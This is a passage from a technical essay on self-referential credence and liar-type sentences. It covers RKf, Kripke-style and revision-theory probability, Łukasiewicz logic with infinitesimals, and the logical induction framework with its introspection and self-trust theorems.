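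RKf doesn't determine which case holds. If it proved L, it would also prove 'P'(L) = 1 by law 8, which contradicts L. If it proved "not L", it would prove both 'P'(L) = 1, which is equivalent to "not L", and 'P'(L) = 0, by laws 8 and 7. So if RKf is consistent, it neither proves nor refutes L, and it can't prove either that the reasoner is certain of L or that the reasoner isn't.

### An interpretation in the ordinary numbers

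Cieśliński and colleagues show that RKf is consistent by interpreting it in the standard model of arithmetic. They assign credences in stages. At stage 0, every sentence has credence 0. At each later stage, a sentence has credence 1 if it was true at the previous stage and 0 otherwise. Mathematical sentences keep the same credence from stage 1 onwards, but L's credence keeps changing. L is true at stage 0, so it has credence 1 at stage 1. That makes it false at stage 1, so it has credence 0 at stage 2, and so on.

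Every theorem of RKf is true from some stage onwards. Law 8 is consistent with this, because if x is true from some stage onwards, it has credence 1 from the next stage onwards. The set of all sentences that eventually stay true can be extended to a complete, consistent theory. Giving credence 1 to every sentence in that theory and 0 to all others yields an interpretation on which all of RKf's theorems are true.

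The resulting reasoner has credence 0 or 1 in L, so it is certain of a falsehood either way, but only because the construction uses a single complete theory. Neither L nor its negation eventually stays true, so some complete extensions of the collection contain L and others contain "not L". Averaging the credences from one extension of each kind gives a reasoner with credence 0.5 in L. The laws still hold, since both extensions contain all of RKf's theorems and agree about mathematics. Other weights can give L any rational credence between 0 and 1. RKf therefore allows a reasoner to be falsely certain about L but doesn't require it.

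RKf is not omega-inconsistent, because all its theorems are true of the ordinary numbers. The authors' other system, RKσ, is omega-inconsistent and adds a law about infinitely many cases. The authors also prove that RKf is conservative, which means the background theory already proves every sentence without 'P' that RKf proves. This isn't obvious, because strong axioms for truth can yield new theorems about numbers. But a proof in RKf applies law 8 only finitely many times, so the authors can translate it into a language with finitely many truth predicates, each applying only to sentences from lower levels. Those predicates have laws for "not" and "or" but no general law for "every", and the authors show that these laws yield no new mathematics.

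RKf therefore does not prove that the reasoner is certain of the background theory's consistency, even though the reasoner is certain of it. If RKf proved this, then by law 4 it would also prove the consistency itself, and the background theory would have to prove it too.

### Certainty about everything the system proves

Law 8 works on one sentence at a time. From a proof of x, it gives a proof that x has credence 1. We might want to add the general statement that everything the system proves has credence 1, which should be true of any reasonable system of this kind. Because certainty here doesn't imply truth, this statement also looks safer than the claim that everything the system proves is true, which Löb's theorem rules out.

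The authors show that no consistent system can prove the general statement about itself. Let S be a system that extends RKf, with law 8 applying to everything S proves, and suppose that S proves the general statement about S. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence K that holds exactly when S proves K and yet K's credence is below 1. The proof then has four steps:

1. The general statement implies that K does not hold, so S proves "not K".
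2. By law 8, S proves that "not K" has credence 1. By law 7, it also proves that K has credence 0.
3. According to the general statement, K would have credence 1 if S proved it. So S proves that S does not prove K.
4. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, so S has in effect proved its own consistency. By the second incompleteness theorem, S is inconsistent.

Self-reference isn't essential to this proof. We can replace K with "0 = 1" and skip the first step, since S proves that 0 is not 1.

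A system can still have a general axiom that gives credence 1 to everything provable in a weaker system. Campbell-Moore describes two theories with such axioms, PT1 and PT2, which Leitgeb published in 2012. PT1's axiom covers everything provable in Peano arithmetic, with induction extended to the new vocabulary, and PT2's covers everything provable in PT1. For its own theorems, PT1 has only the rule that if it proves x, then x has credence at least 1 − 1/n, for each n. PT1 also lets us infer x from a proof that x has credence 1, a rule that Leitgeb and two co-authors later saw no reason to trust. PT1 is consistent, so the rule is not contradictory in itself, but that is no reason to believe the conclusions drawn from it.

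Cieśliński and colleagues ask whether a conditional version of the general statement might do better. The credence of x given y is the credence of "x and y" divided by the credence of y. They ask whether a consistent extension S of RKf could prove that every sentence x has credence 1 given that S proves x, whenever "S proves x" has credence above 0. They believed this question was open, and there seems to be no published answer, but RKf's laws imply that no such extension exists.

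To see this, let x be "0 = 1" and let B be "S proves that 0 = 1". S refutes "0 = 1 and B", so it has credence 0. If B had credence above 0, the credence of "0 = 1" given B would be 0, but the conditional statement requires it to be 1. S therefore proves that B has credence 0 and "not B" has credence 1. B is about the codes of proofs, so it is a sentence of arithmetic that does not contain 'P'. By law 4, S then proves "not B", which states that S is consistent. By the second incompleteness theorem, S is therefore inconsistent.

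This argument depends on law 4. Without it, S would prove only that the reasoner is certain of S's consistency, which is compatible with the second incompleteness theorem. So a system that allows uncertainty about mathematics might still be able to use the conditional version.

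## Systems that change how truth or credence is assigned

Outer reflection and RKf both treat L as either true or false and give it exactly one credence. Some logicians think these assumptions cause the trouble. Some theories of the liar sentence leave it without a truth value, others let its truth value keep changing, and others put its value somewhere between true and false. Campbell-Moore and Hannes Leitgeb have extended the first two kinds to credence. We can compare them using L and the earlier sentence π, which is true exactly when its own credence is below 1/2.

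### Leaving some sentences open

Campbell-Moore (2015), in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, argues that banning sentences like L from the language, though simpler, would exclude too much. Suppose Smith, a candidate for prime minister, says that he has low credence in everything the next prime minister says today. If Smith wins, his remark refers to itself, although nothing in its wording shows this. It is also hard to express ordinary generalisations such as "Annie is certain that Billy is unsure of something" in languages designed to prevent self-reference.

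Campbell-Moore therefore keeps these sentences and adapts a theory of truth that Saul Kripke published in 1975. In Kripke's theory, a sentence about the truth of another sentence gets a truth value only after the other sentence has one. We first accept "0 = 0", and then we can accept "'0 = 0' is true". The liar sentence is about its own truth, so it never gets a truth value, because it would need to have one already.

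Credence also requires a set of possible worlds. Each world settles the facts that don't involve truth or credence, and it comes with the weights that the reasoner would give to all the worlds if it were in that one. At stage 0, every sentence is open. At each later stage, we go through the worlds and apply these rules:

- If a sentence mentions neither truth nor credence, accept it in the worlds where it holds and reject it in the others.
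- Accept "x is true" if x was accepted at the previous stage, and reject it if x was rejected.
- Accept "the credence in x is at least r" if the worlds that have accepted x weigh at least r in total. Reject it if the worlds that have rejected x weigh more than 1 − r.
- Accept "x or y" if we accept either part, and reject it if we reject both.

In Campbell-Moore's example, an urn holds 30 balls each of yellow, blue and red. Someone draws a ball and tells the reasoner only whether it is yellow. If the ball is blue, the reasoner gives the blue and red worlds weight 1/2 each. The colour of the ball in each world is settled at stage 1. In the blue world, "the credence in blue is 1/2" is accepted at stage 2, and "the reasoner is certain that the credence in blue is 1/2" is accepted at stage 3.

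Some credences are ranges. Suppose three worlds have equal weight, and x is accepted in one, rejected in another and open in the third. Then we know only that the credence in x lies between 1/3 and 2/3, so we accept that it is at least 0.3, reject that it is at least 0.7, and can't yet say whether it is at least 0.5.

Later stages never reverse an earlier verdict, so the process eventually reaches a stage after which nothing changes. π and L are still open at that point. We can accept π only if the worlds that have already rejected it have a total weight of more than 1/2, and reject it only if the worlds that have already accepted it have a total weight of at least 1/2. No world has done either at stage 0, so π is open at stage 1 and, for the same reason, at every later stage. L also stays open, because accepting it requires rejections with positive weight and rejecting it requires acceptances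 with a total weight of 1. Both sentences therefore have a credence range from 0 to 1 at every stage.

Campbell-Moore then returns to classical logic by "closing off" the result: any statement of the form "x is true" or "the credence in x is at least r" that the process left open becomes false. So it is false that the credence in L is at least 1, and the reasoner is not certain of L. It is also false that the credence in L is below 1, because the system defines this as "the credence in 'not L' is at least some positive number", and L is therefore false.

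Factivity holds here for every sentence, including self-referential ones, as long as the reasoner gives the actual world positive weight. If the reasoner is certain of x, the worlds that accept x have a total weight of 1, so they must include the actual world. Any sentence a world accepts is also true there after closing off, so x is true. The weight condition only rules out cases like the infinitely thin dart, where the actual world has zero weight.

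The Kaplan-Montague result forces the system to give up necessitation. "L or not L" is a logical truth, but the process never accepts it, so its credence also ranges from 0 to 1, as does the credence of the contradiction "L and not L". Campbell-Moore replies that the ends of these ranges still obey the laws of a non-classical probability based on Stephen Kleene's three-valued logic. Also, only problematic sentences lack an exact credence. Most sentences that people want to use have one, and so does "0 = 0 or the liar sentence", whose credence is 1. A more practical gap is that the system has no conditional credences, which a Bayesian reasoner needs in order to learn from evidence.

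### Introspection with a truth predicate

Exact introspection contradicts the laws of probability in a classical setting, but Campbell-Moore's system allows a version of it. A reasoner that is certain of its own weights in every world can still fail to be certain that its credence in x is not at least r, even when this is true. For example, after closing off, the credence in L is not at least 1, but the reasoner isn't certain of this because the process never accepted the statement that says so.

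Campbell-Moore solves this by adding a truth predicate. The principle becomes that if it is *true* that the credence in x is not at least r, then the reasoner is certain that it is not. "True" applies only to what the process has accepted, so the principle requires nothing about L. The philosopher Johannes Stern had proposed the same strategy for principles about necessity. He thinks we should use a truth predicate to move between a sentence and its quotation. In the original principle, the first half asserts a sentence about credence and the second half quotes it. With the truth predicate added, both halves quote the sentence, and both depend only on what the process has accepted.

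The principle for "at least r", without the "not", holds even without the truth predicate. We could keep it and drop the one with "not", but Campbell-Moore considers this unsystematic. Either way, the reasoner isn't certain of L and doesn't know that it isn't certain, so the repair weakens the introspection requirement in the problem cases.

Campbell-Moore's 2016 thesis describes a variant that keeps all logical truths certain. It represents the reasoner by a set of coherent credence functions instead of one. If the reasoner has only one possible world, a function that gives L a credence below 1 makes L true, so it recommends credence 1. A function that gives L credence 1 makes L false, so it recommends credence 0. The set of credences {0, 1} is stable because each member recommends the other, and the same set is stable for π. Every function in the set gives "L or not L" credence 1.

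If all the functions give x credence 1, then x is true on all of them. But the statement "if L has credence 1, then L" is false on the functions that give L credence 1. Campbell-Moore also reports an objection from Jack Spencer that if the reasoner's state of mind is the whole set of functions, an introspective reasoner should be able to recognise this, and then the old conflict seems to return. The thesis leaves this problem to future work.

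### Revising credences forever

Revision theories give L a truth value and an exact credence at every stage, but neither stays fixed across stages. Anil Gupta and Hans Herzberger independently developed the original theory for truth. It revises which sentences count as true based on what held one stage before, as the consistency proof for RKf did with credences, so the liar sentence alternates between true and false. That proof used the sequence of stages only as a tool, but revision theorists think the sequence itself explains how the paradoxical sentences behave.

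In *Probability for the Revision Theory of Truth*, Campbell-Moore, Horsten and Leitgeb (2019) turn the alternation into a probability by measuring how often each sentence is true across the stages, an idea they credit to Leitgeb. They point out that a sentence may be true for long runs of stages and false only occasionally. The original theory still classes it as paradoxical, just like the liar sentence, which is true much less often.

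Leitgeb (2008), in *On the Probabilistic Convention T*, proposed that x and "x is true" should always have the same credence, even though they can't always have the same truth value. Frequencies achieve this in the long run. At each stage, "x is true" takes the value x had at the previous stage, so over n stages the two frequencies differ by at most 1/n. In 2012 Leitgeb used the frequencies to define credences in a language that can describe those credences. A sentence's credence at each stage is the fraction of earlier stages at which it held.

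If every sentence starts with credence 0, L is true at stage 0. Its credence at stage 1 is therefore 1, which makes it false there. By stage 2 it has been true at one of the two earlier stages, so its credence is 1/2 and it is true again. It stays true from then on, and its credence rises through 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5 towards 1. The credence of π repeatedly returns to 1/2, which makes π false, and then falls below 1/2, which makes π true. The last column of the table covers a second version of the theory, described below.

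| Stage | π, by frequency | L, by frequency | π and L, by weight of worlds (one world) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 0 |
| 5 | 2/5 | 4/5 | 1 |
| First limit stage | 1/2 | 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Next stage | 0 | 0 | The other one |

The first limit stage comes after all the finite stages, so there is no stage just before it to calculate from. For truth, the usual rule is that if a sentence's truth value has settled in the earlier stages, the limit stage keeps it. Campbell-Moore (2017), in *Limits in the Revision Theory*, argues that concepts involving real numbers need a more general rule, which also carries over other properties of the earlier stages. We can't carry over all of them, as L shows. From stage 2 onwards, L's credence is always below 1, but it eventually stays above 0.9, above 0.99, and above every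 other number less than 1. No real number can meet all these conditions.

The rule in the thesis carries over only "closed" properties, those that survive taking limits. "At least 0.99" is closed but "below 1" is not, so L gets credence 1 at the limit. Later limit stages follow the same rule, except that disturbances confined to a finite number of stages just after an earlier limit don't count. This exception is needed because the frequency count restarts at every limit stage. L is false at the limit, so its credence is 0 at the next stage. It then climbs back towards 1 and reaches it at the next limit.

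At every limit stage, the reasoner is certain of L, L is false, and π has credence 1/2. Outer reflection requires the same credences, and factivity fails in the same place. Certainty does imply truth from stage 1 onwards for sentences that mention neither truth nor credence.

That last guarantee has limited value because this version cannot represent ordinary uncertainty. If a coin lands heads, "heads" holds at every stage and has credence 1 from stage 1 onwards. Campbell-Moore therefore gives a second version based on possible worlds. In this version, the credence of a sentence is the total weight of the worlds where it held at the previous stage, so "heads" can have credence 1/2. For sentences that mention neither truth nor credence, certainty implies truth if the actual world has positive weight.

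With only one world, both π and L alternate between credence 1 and credence 0. "The credence is 0 or 1" is a closed property, so it carries over to the limit, but the rule doesn't determine which value the credence takes. Campbell-Moore also considers a weaker rule that takes a generalised average called a Banach limit. This gives both sentences credence 1/2 at the first limit stage, where L is true and π is false. It also keeps the credences of x and "x is true" equal at limit stages, which the stronger rule does not do in this version. Campbell-Moore still prefers the stronger rule, because a single condition then guarantees coherent credences at the limits.

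An obvious objection is that the values never settle, so the theory doesn't specify the reasoner's credence in L. Campbell-Moore accepts that singling out any stage as correct is problematic, and presents this as a drawback of keeping classical logic and ordinary probability. The best candidates are the limit stages, where the credences are coherent and, in the frequency version, x and "x is true" have equal credence. But infinitely many interpretations satisfy the rule at each limit, and the proof that one exists doesn't show how to choose among them. The credences there are also omega-inconsistent, so the reasoner is certain of each case of some generalisation and certain that the generalisation is false. And if we pick a limit stage of the frequency version, the reasoner is again certain of L and wrong.

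### Values between true and false

A third approach gives the liar sentence a permanent value that is neither true nor false. The essay *Infinitesimally False* defends a version of Jan Łukasiewicz's logic, in which truth values are real numbers from 0 to 1. If x has value v, then "not x" has value 1 − v, and "x is true" has the same value as x. The liar sentence's value must therefore satisfy v = 1 − v, which gives 1/2. We find this value by solving an equation, so there are no stages.

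Three truth values, 0, 1/2 and 1, would not be enough to avoid paradox, because "this sentence is neither true nor half-true" has no consistent value. Adding a fourth value allows another paradox. With a continuum of values from 0 to 1, we can plot the value a sentence ought to have against the value we assume for it. If the graph has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and the sentence can consistently have the value at that point. A similar argument works for any finite collection of sentences.

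π and L do have jumps, even if we rewrite them to be about truth values instead of credences. "The value of this sentence is below 1" should have value 0 if its value is 1, and value 1 otherwise, so no value works. The same goes for a threshold of 1/2. A commenter on the essay made this point with the sentence "This sentence has truth value 0", which is paradoxical however many values there are. The reply conceded that the logic can't express such sharp tests, only approximations to them, and called this a real compromise but a smaller one than many rival theories require.

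The natural stand-in for π is the ordinary liar sentence, which has value 1/2. For L, we can use a sentence equivalent to n copies of its own negation joined by the logic's strong "or", which adds the values of its parts and caps the total at 1. The sentence's value v satisfies v = n(1 − v), so v = n/(n + 1), which is 0.9 for n = 9 and 0.999 for n = 999. As n grows, the sentence approximates L more closely and its value approaches 1.

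The problem returns if the language can generalise over every n. In 1994 Greg Restall constructed a sentence that amounts to "for some n, the approximation with n copies holds". If its value is less than 1, a large enough n brings the right-hand side up to 1, and if its value is 1, the right-hand side is 0. So the sentence behaves like L and has no possible value. Restall proved that the theory is omega-inconsistent. The philosopher Hartry Field had called the version without quantifiers in some ways the most successful theory considered in his book *Saving Truth from Paradox*, but Restall's result led him to reject the approach.

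*Infinitesimally False* argues that Field gave up too soon and should have added more truth values. It uses nonstandard analysis, which has infinitesimals and also "hyperfinite" numbers, larger than every ordinary whole number. If n can go no higher than some hyperfinite number N, then the truth value v of Restall's sentence satisfies v = N(1 − v), so v is 1 − 1/(N + 1), which is infinitesimally less than 1. The reasoner in Christiano and colleagues' framework was wrongly certain that its credence in L fell short of 1 by less than any positive rational, but in this logic the corresponding claim about the truth value of Restall's sentence is correct.

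In this logic, "if x is true, then x" has value 1 for every sentence in the language, so a fully true sentence can't fail to hold. This is not quite factivity, because truth values aren't credences. The value of "x and y" depends only on the values of x and y, which isn't so for probabilities. On one toss of a fair coin, "heads" and "tails" each have probability 1/2, but "heads and tails" has probability 0 while "heads and heads" has probability 1/2. The logic is a better fit for vague statements such as "that box is small", which can be partly true.

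The infinitesimals also cause a problem for "every" and "some". Łukasiewicz logic gives "every number has property A" the greatest value that is no higher than the value of any instance. If the instances have values 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, any infinitesimal is below all of them, but so is twice that infinitesimal, so there is no greatest one. The essay therefore limits quantifiers to N cases, so that there is always a lowest value. But the axioms for addition use "for every number", and with this limit they may cover only N numbers, which would make the theory weaker than Peano arithmetic. According to the essay, the result may be a series of theories that can each define truth only for smaller ones, much like the hierarchy of languages the approach was meant to avoid. The essay shows that Restall's argument no longer works, but it doesn't prove the new theory consistent.

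## Logical induction, where certainty arrives only in the limit

In a revision theory, the credence in L keeps changing because L is about that credence. People usually change their minds about mathematics because they think for longer and find more proofs. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) studies a reasoner that does the same. The reasoner has a new set of credences every day, and the paper judges it by how they develop over infinitely many days, not by its credences on any single day.

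Such a reasoner can't be expected to be coherent on any given day, because coherence would require certainty about theorems it hasn't proved yet. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require coherence only in the limit, and they use a different standard to achieve it.

### Credences as prices

Logical induction treats the reasoner as running a market in sentences. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Every day the reasoner sets a price at which anyone can buy or sell each share. That price is the reasoner's credence in the sentence, so 75 cents means 0.75. A slow deductive process also outputs theorems of some background theory. By day n, for example, it might have output every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

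The traders are computer programs that try to profit from bad prices. On day n, a trader outputs a strategy for how many shares to buy or sell, given all the prices through that day. The program has to be efficient, meaning its running time on day n is at most polynomial in n. The strategy also has to be continuous, so a tiny change in price can't make the trader switch abruptly from buying to selling.

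We also need to value shares in sentences that are not yet settled. On each day, we consider every way of labelling the sentences true or false that respects "not", "and" and "or" and agrees with the theorems published so far. Each labelling gives the trader's holdings a value. A trader exploits the market if these values, over all days and labellings, never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit. The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the market. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that meets this criterion.

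For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share every day. The trader can lose only what it spends before the deductive process publishes the theorem. After that, each new share costs 50 cents and is certainly worth $1, so the profits grow without limit.

A trader can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose the theory proves "x or y" but proves neither x nor y. A trader that buys ten shares of x at 20 cents and ten of y at 30 cents spends $5. Once the deductive process publishes "x or y", every labelling consistent with it makes at least one of x and y true, so the shares are worth at least $10.

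The logical induction criterion is a weaker version of the Dutch book argument, an older test of rationality that a reasoner fails if it would accept a set of bets guaranteed to lose money. A bookmaker who knows a theorem that the reasoner hasn't proved can set up such bets, so only a reasoner that already knows every theorem passes. The weaker criterion allows limited losses and excludes betting strategies that take too long to compute.

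### Why an algorithm can meet the criterion

The day's prices have to take account of the day's trades, but the trades depend on the prices. Garrabrant and colleagues resolve this circularity with a fixed-point theorem. The proof in the 2013 draft also used a fixed-point theorem to resolve a similar circularity.

If there is only one trader, we can work out how many shares of each sentence it would buy or sell at any given set of prices. We then adjust each price by adding the number it would buy or subtracting the number it would sell, and limit the result to between 0 and 1. This adjustment is continuous because the trader's strategy is, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that it leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys a share only if it already costs $1, since otherwise the adjustment would raise the price. Likewise, it sells a share only if the price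 is $0, so neither trade can make a profit.

A computer can find rational prices close enough to these that the trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, whichever labelling is correct. The trader's total gain over all days is then less than $1.

The algorithm handles every efficient trader at once by combining them into one firm. It lists the traders, makes a copy of each for every whole-dollar budget, and gives the copy of trader k with budget b a weight of 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. All the copies together can lose only a limited amount, so if any one trader could exploit the market, the firm could too. The algorithm sets prices that the firm can't exploit, so no efficient trader can exploit them either.

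Continuity makes this work for self-referential sentences. Suppose a sentence is true exactly when its price today is below 50 cents. If traders could buy whenever the price was below 50 cents and sell otherwise, no price would balance the market. A continuous trader has only limited precision near 50 cents, much as the reasoner in the 2013 draft knew its credences only to within a tiny error.

### Certainty and provability in the limit

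Write Pₙ(x) for the credence in x on day n. If the background theory is consistent, every logical inductor over it has these properties:

- Convergence: for every sentence x, Pₙ(x) approaches a limit, P∞(x), as n grows.
- Limit coherence: P∞ is coherent, with P∞(x) = 1 if the theory proves x and P∞(x) = 0 if the theory refutes x.
- Non-dogmatism: if the theory does not prove x, then P∞(x) < 1, and if the theory does not refute x, then P∞(x) > 0.

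Each of the three proofs describes a trader that would exploit any market without the property it establishes. If a price kept swinging between two levels forever, a trader could repeatedly buy low and sell high. If a theorem's price settled below $1, a trader could wait until the theorem is proved and then buy a share every day.

To show non-dogmatism, suppose that the price of x approaches 0 although the theory doesn't refute x. A trader buys one share when the price falls below 1/2, another when it falls below 1/4, and so on. It never spends more than $1 in total, but the number of shares it holds grows without limit. Some labelling always makes x true, so the possible value of those shares also grows without limit.

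Limit coherence and non-dogmatism together imply that, in the limit, P∞(x) = 1 if and only if the theory proves x, even when x is about the reasoner's own credences. If the axioms are true, factivity holds as well. If they are consistent but false, factivity fails because the reasoner becomes certain of a false axiom. For example, a logical inductor that works from Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" becomes certain that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent.

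Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a program could achieve this link between certainty and proof just by giving every sentence credence 0 and raising that to 1 when it finds a proof. But its credences wouldn't be coherent in the limit, because an undecidable sentence and its negation would both stay at 0. Its credence in a sentence also wouldn't respond to any evidence short of a proof.

A logical inductor often does much better. By a property called provability induction, for any efficiently computable list of theorems x₁, x₂, and so on, its credence Pₙ(xₙ) approaches 1 as n grows, however long the proofs are. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the theory can't prove this in general. The theory can still prove it for each input by running the program, and the reasoner learns to expect one of those outputs on the next input long before the run finishes.

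The theory can't prove the general claim, however, so the inductor's credence in it never approaches 1. Similarly, for any computable function f, as n grows, a logical inductor over Peano arithmetic assigns credence approaching 1 on day n to the claim that no proof of a contradiction has f(n) or fewer symbols. But its limiting credence that Peano arithmetic is consistent is strictly between 0 and 1. It therefore violates the Gaifman condition, which would require certainty here.

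### Knowing today's credences

A program computes the prices, so arithmetic can describe them, and the reasoner can have credences about its own credences. The introspection theorem covers any efficiently computable list of sentences xₙ, with lower and upper bounds aₙ and bₙ that may depend on the prices. For any efficiently computable positive rational margins δₙ that shrink to 0, there are positive errors εₙ that also shrink to 0, such that on every day n:

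- if Pₙ(xₙ) is between aₙ + δₙ and bₙ − δₙ, the credence in "aₙ < Pₙ(xₙ) < bₙ" is above 1 − εₙ;
- if Pₙ(xₙ) is not between aₙ − δₙ and bₙ + δₙ, that credence is below εₙ.

Outer reflection had only one direction, because adding its converse led to a contradiction. The introspection theorem has both directions, but it replaces certainty with high credence and does not cover values within δₙ of a bound, which is where the values of liar sentences end up.

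Fix a rational threshold p strictly between 0 and 1, and let xₙ be a sentence that is provably true if and only if Pₙ(xₙ) < p. By the paradox resistance theorem, Pₙ(xₙ) approaches p. With a threshold of 0.8, the price Pₙ(xₙ) settles so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can profit from guessing which side it will fall on. The proportion of these sentences that are true comes arbitrarily close to 0.8 infinitely often.

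The theorem doesn't cover a threshold of 1, the case closest to L, but we can work it out from the criterion. Let Lₙ be true exactly when its credence on day n is below 1, and suppose the credence were exactly 1 on infinitely many days. Lₙ would be false on each of those days. A trader could sell one share of Lₙ on day n if the price was $1, reducing the amount smoothly to nothing as the price fell to 1 − 1/n². It would risk at most 1/n² dollars on day n, so its total risk would be finite. But it would gain $1 on each false sentence, so it would exploit the market, which the criterion rules out.

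The credence is therefore exactly 1 on at most finitely many days. On every other day Lₙ is true, and the theory can prove it by computing the price. By provability induction, Pₙ(Lₙ) approaches 1. So on all but finitely many days, the reasoner's credence in Lₙ really is slightly below 1, whereas the reasoner of the 2013 draft wrongly believed this about its credence in L.

Lₙ is about a single day, so the reasoner can become certain of it later without making it false. To test the limit, we need a sentence about it.

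### A sentence about its own limiting credence

Let M be a sentence that is true exactly when P∞(M) < 1. Arithmetic can express this condition as "for some rational number r below 1, the credence in M stays below r from some day onwards", and the diagonal lemma then supplies M. Suppose the axioms of the background theory are true. Then:

1. If the theory proved M, limit coherence would make P∞(M) equal to 1, and M would be false. A theory with true axioms proves nothing false, so it does not prove M.
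2. By non-dogmatism, P∞(M) is therefore below 1.
3. This is the condition for M to be true, so M is true.
4. The theory can't refute a true sentence, so P∞(M) is also above 0.

M is therefore true and unprovable, and the reasoner's credence in it never approaches 1. Like Gödel's G, M is true exactly when the theory does not prove it. The table compares M with the two earlier liar sentences whose threshold is 1.

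| Sentence | True exactly when | Credence | True? | Provable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L, for the 2013 reasoner | Its credence is below 1 | 1 | No | No |
| Lₙ, for a logical inductor | Its credence on day n is below 1 | Just below 1 on day n, and 1 in the limit | Yes, with finitely many exceptions | Yes, with the same exceptions |
| M, for a logical inductor | Its limiting credence is below 1 | Strictly between 0 and 1 in the limit | Yes | No |

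The argument that forced L to have credence 1 fails for M because it relied on outer reflection, which P∞ does not satisfy. If it did, then P∞(M) < 1 would make the reasoner certain in the limit that P∞(M) < 1, and so certain of M. But P∞ is certain only of theorems, and "P∞(M) < 1" is true but not a theorem. A logical inductor thus avoids false certainty about M by remaining unsure whether its limiting credence in M is below 1.

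Being unsure of M seems a less serious mistake than being certain of something false, if it is a mistake at all. A false certainty makes whatever the reasoner infers from it unreliable, while a reasoner that is unsure of M only lacks a truth that its axioms don't establish. We can establish M, but only by assuming that the axioms are true, which the theory can't prove.

### How little one day's credence guarantees

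The link between certainty and proof holds for P∞, but the reasoner never has P∞ as its credences. No program can compute P∞, because P∞ is coherent and certain of every theorem. A logical inductor's prices are computable by definition, so a reasoner whose credences were P∞ every day would not be a logical inductor.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can compute a deadline for every sentence and every margin, meaning a day after which the sentence's credence stays within that margin of 1 if the sentence is provable. For a margin of 0.01, the credence in a provable sentence would have to stay above 0.99 after the deadline. If such a program existed, we could find out whether any sentence x was provable by running two searches at once. One would look for a proof of x, and would succeed if x is provable. The other would look for a margin and a day after its deadline on which the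 credence in x was still too low. It would succeed if x isn't provable, because the limiting credence is then below 1. But no program can decide provability for every sentence of a theory with enough arithmetic.

A high credence on a particular day therefore guarantees nothing about that sentence. "Logical Induction" also proves that changing the prices on finitely many days never affects whether a market is a logical inductor. On day 23, we could set every credence to 0, or set the credence of "0 = 1" to exactly 1, and the sequence would still meet the criterion. Bayesian learning could never undo either mistake, but a logical inductor eventually corrects it, though we can't say in general how long this will take.

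The algorithm in "Logical Induction" has similar gaps every day, even without tampering. Each day it gives non-zero credence to only finitely many sentences, so infinitely many theorems have credence 0.

Provability induction doesn't close this gap, because it concerns a list of sentences and sets no deadline for the credences to become accurate. It does make the criterion more demanding than a guarantee about the limit alone, since the reasoner must eventually keep pace with every pattern that an efficient program can generate. But we still need a proof to know whether a particular sentence is a theorem. The algorithm isn't intended for practical use, and "Logical Induction" describes its running time as "abysmal".

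### Trusting later credences

A reasoner that can't tell when its credences have settled might still expect them to improve. The self-trust theorem makes this precise. Let f be a rule that picks a later day f(n) for each day n and is easy enough to compute. Take an efficiently computable list of sentences xₙ, efficiently computable positive rational margins δₙ, and rational thresholds pₙ, which may depend on the prices. Let Tₙ be 1 if xₙ is true and 0 if it is false. Let Iₙ be 0 if the credence in xₙ on day f(n) is at most pₙ, and 1 if it is at least pₙ + δₙ, with a straight line in between. If Eₙ is the average value that the reasoner expects on day n, then

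Eₙ(Tₙ × Iₙ) ≳ pₙ × Eₙ(Iₙ),

where ≳ means that any shortfall on the left shrinks to 0 as n grows.

Roughly, the reasoner's credence in xₙ, given that its later credence will be above 0.95, is at least about 0.95. This holds even if its present credence in xₙ is low. If the reasoner thinks such a high later credence is very unlikely, both sides are close to 0 and the theorem is not very informative.

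Liar sentences make the smooth cutoff in Iₙ essential. Suppose xₙ is true exactly when the reasoner's credence in it on day f(n) is below 0.5. The reasoner gives xₙ a credence close to 0 conditional on that later credence being exactly 0.5, since xₙ would then be false, but a credence of about 0.5 conditional only on the later credence being extremely close to 0.5. It can therefore trust its later credences in general while recognising that some of them will be wrong about paradoxical sentences.

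The theorem gives no reason to trust a later credence of exactly 1. When pₙ = 1, no later credence can exceed the threshold, so Iₙ is always 0 and the inequality only compares 0 with 0. The theorem applies to every threshold below 1, but it doesn't include factivity.

This trust also concerns later days, not the limit. *Logical Inductors that trust their limits* (Garrabrant, 2016) considers trust in the limit itself. A commenter there proposed a construction that changes how the deductive process continues if it ever finds Peano arithmetic inconsistent.

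Recent work examines when one logical inductor should trust another. *Abram Demski*, a page from MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, outlines a project in which one inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress and another represents AI progress. *what comes with cheap math*, a 2026 post whose writer used the AI system Claude for the mathematics, has the same aim and considers when people can justifiably trust AI as it improves. The self-trust theorem doesn't answer this, because it compares a reasoner with later days of the same market, and a second inductor may work from different axioms and have different prices.

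Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, suggests a more modest use. A program that must decide how to act towards an unfamiliar program could treat "the other program will cooperate" as a sentence in the market and update its credence while it looks for a proof.

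## Whether a rational agent should ever hold such a credence

Under outer reflection, a coherent reasoner's knowledge of its own credences forces it to be certain of L. An agent with more freedom has to decide what it ought to believe about a sentence when its decision affects whether the sentence is true.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves described some everyday cases in 2013. In one, Alice is up for promotion, and her boss prefers people who lack confidence. Alice can't hide how confident she is, so if her credence that she will be promoted is x, her chance of promotion is 1 − x. The sensible credence in this case is 0.5, because it is the only one that matches the chance it produces.

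In *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, Bowen (2021) considers a harder version, in which the boss promotes Alice if and only if her credence that she will be promoted is below 0.5. "Alice will be promoted" then behaves like π, the sentence that is true exactly when its own credence is below 0.5. It would behave like L if the boss instead promoted Alice unless she was certain that she would be promoted.

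### Caie's case for incoherence

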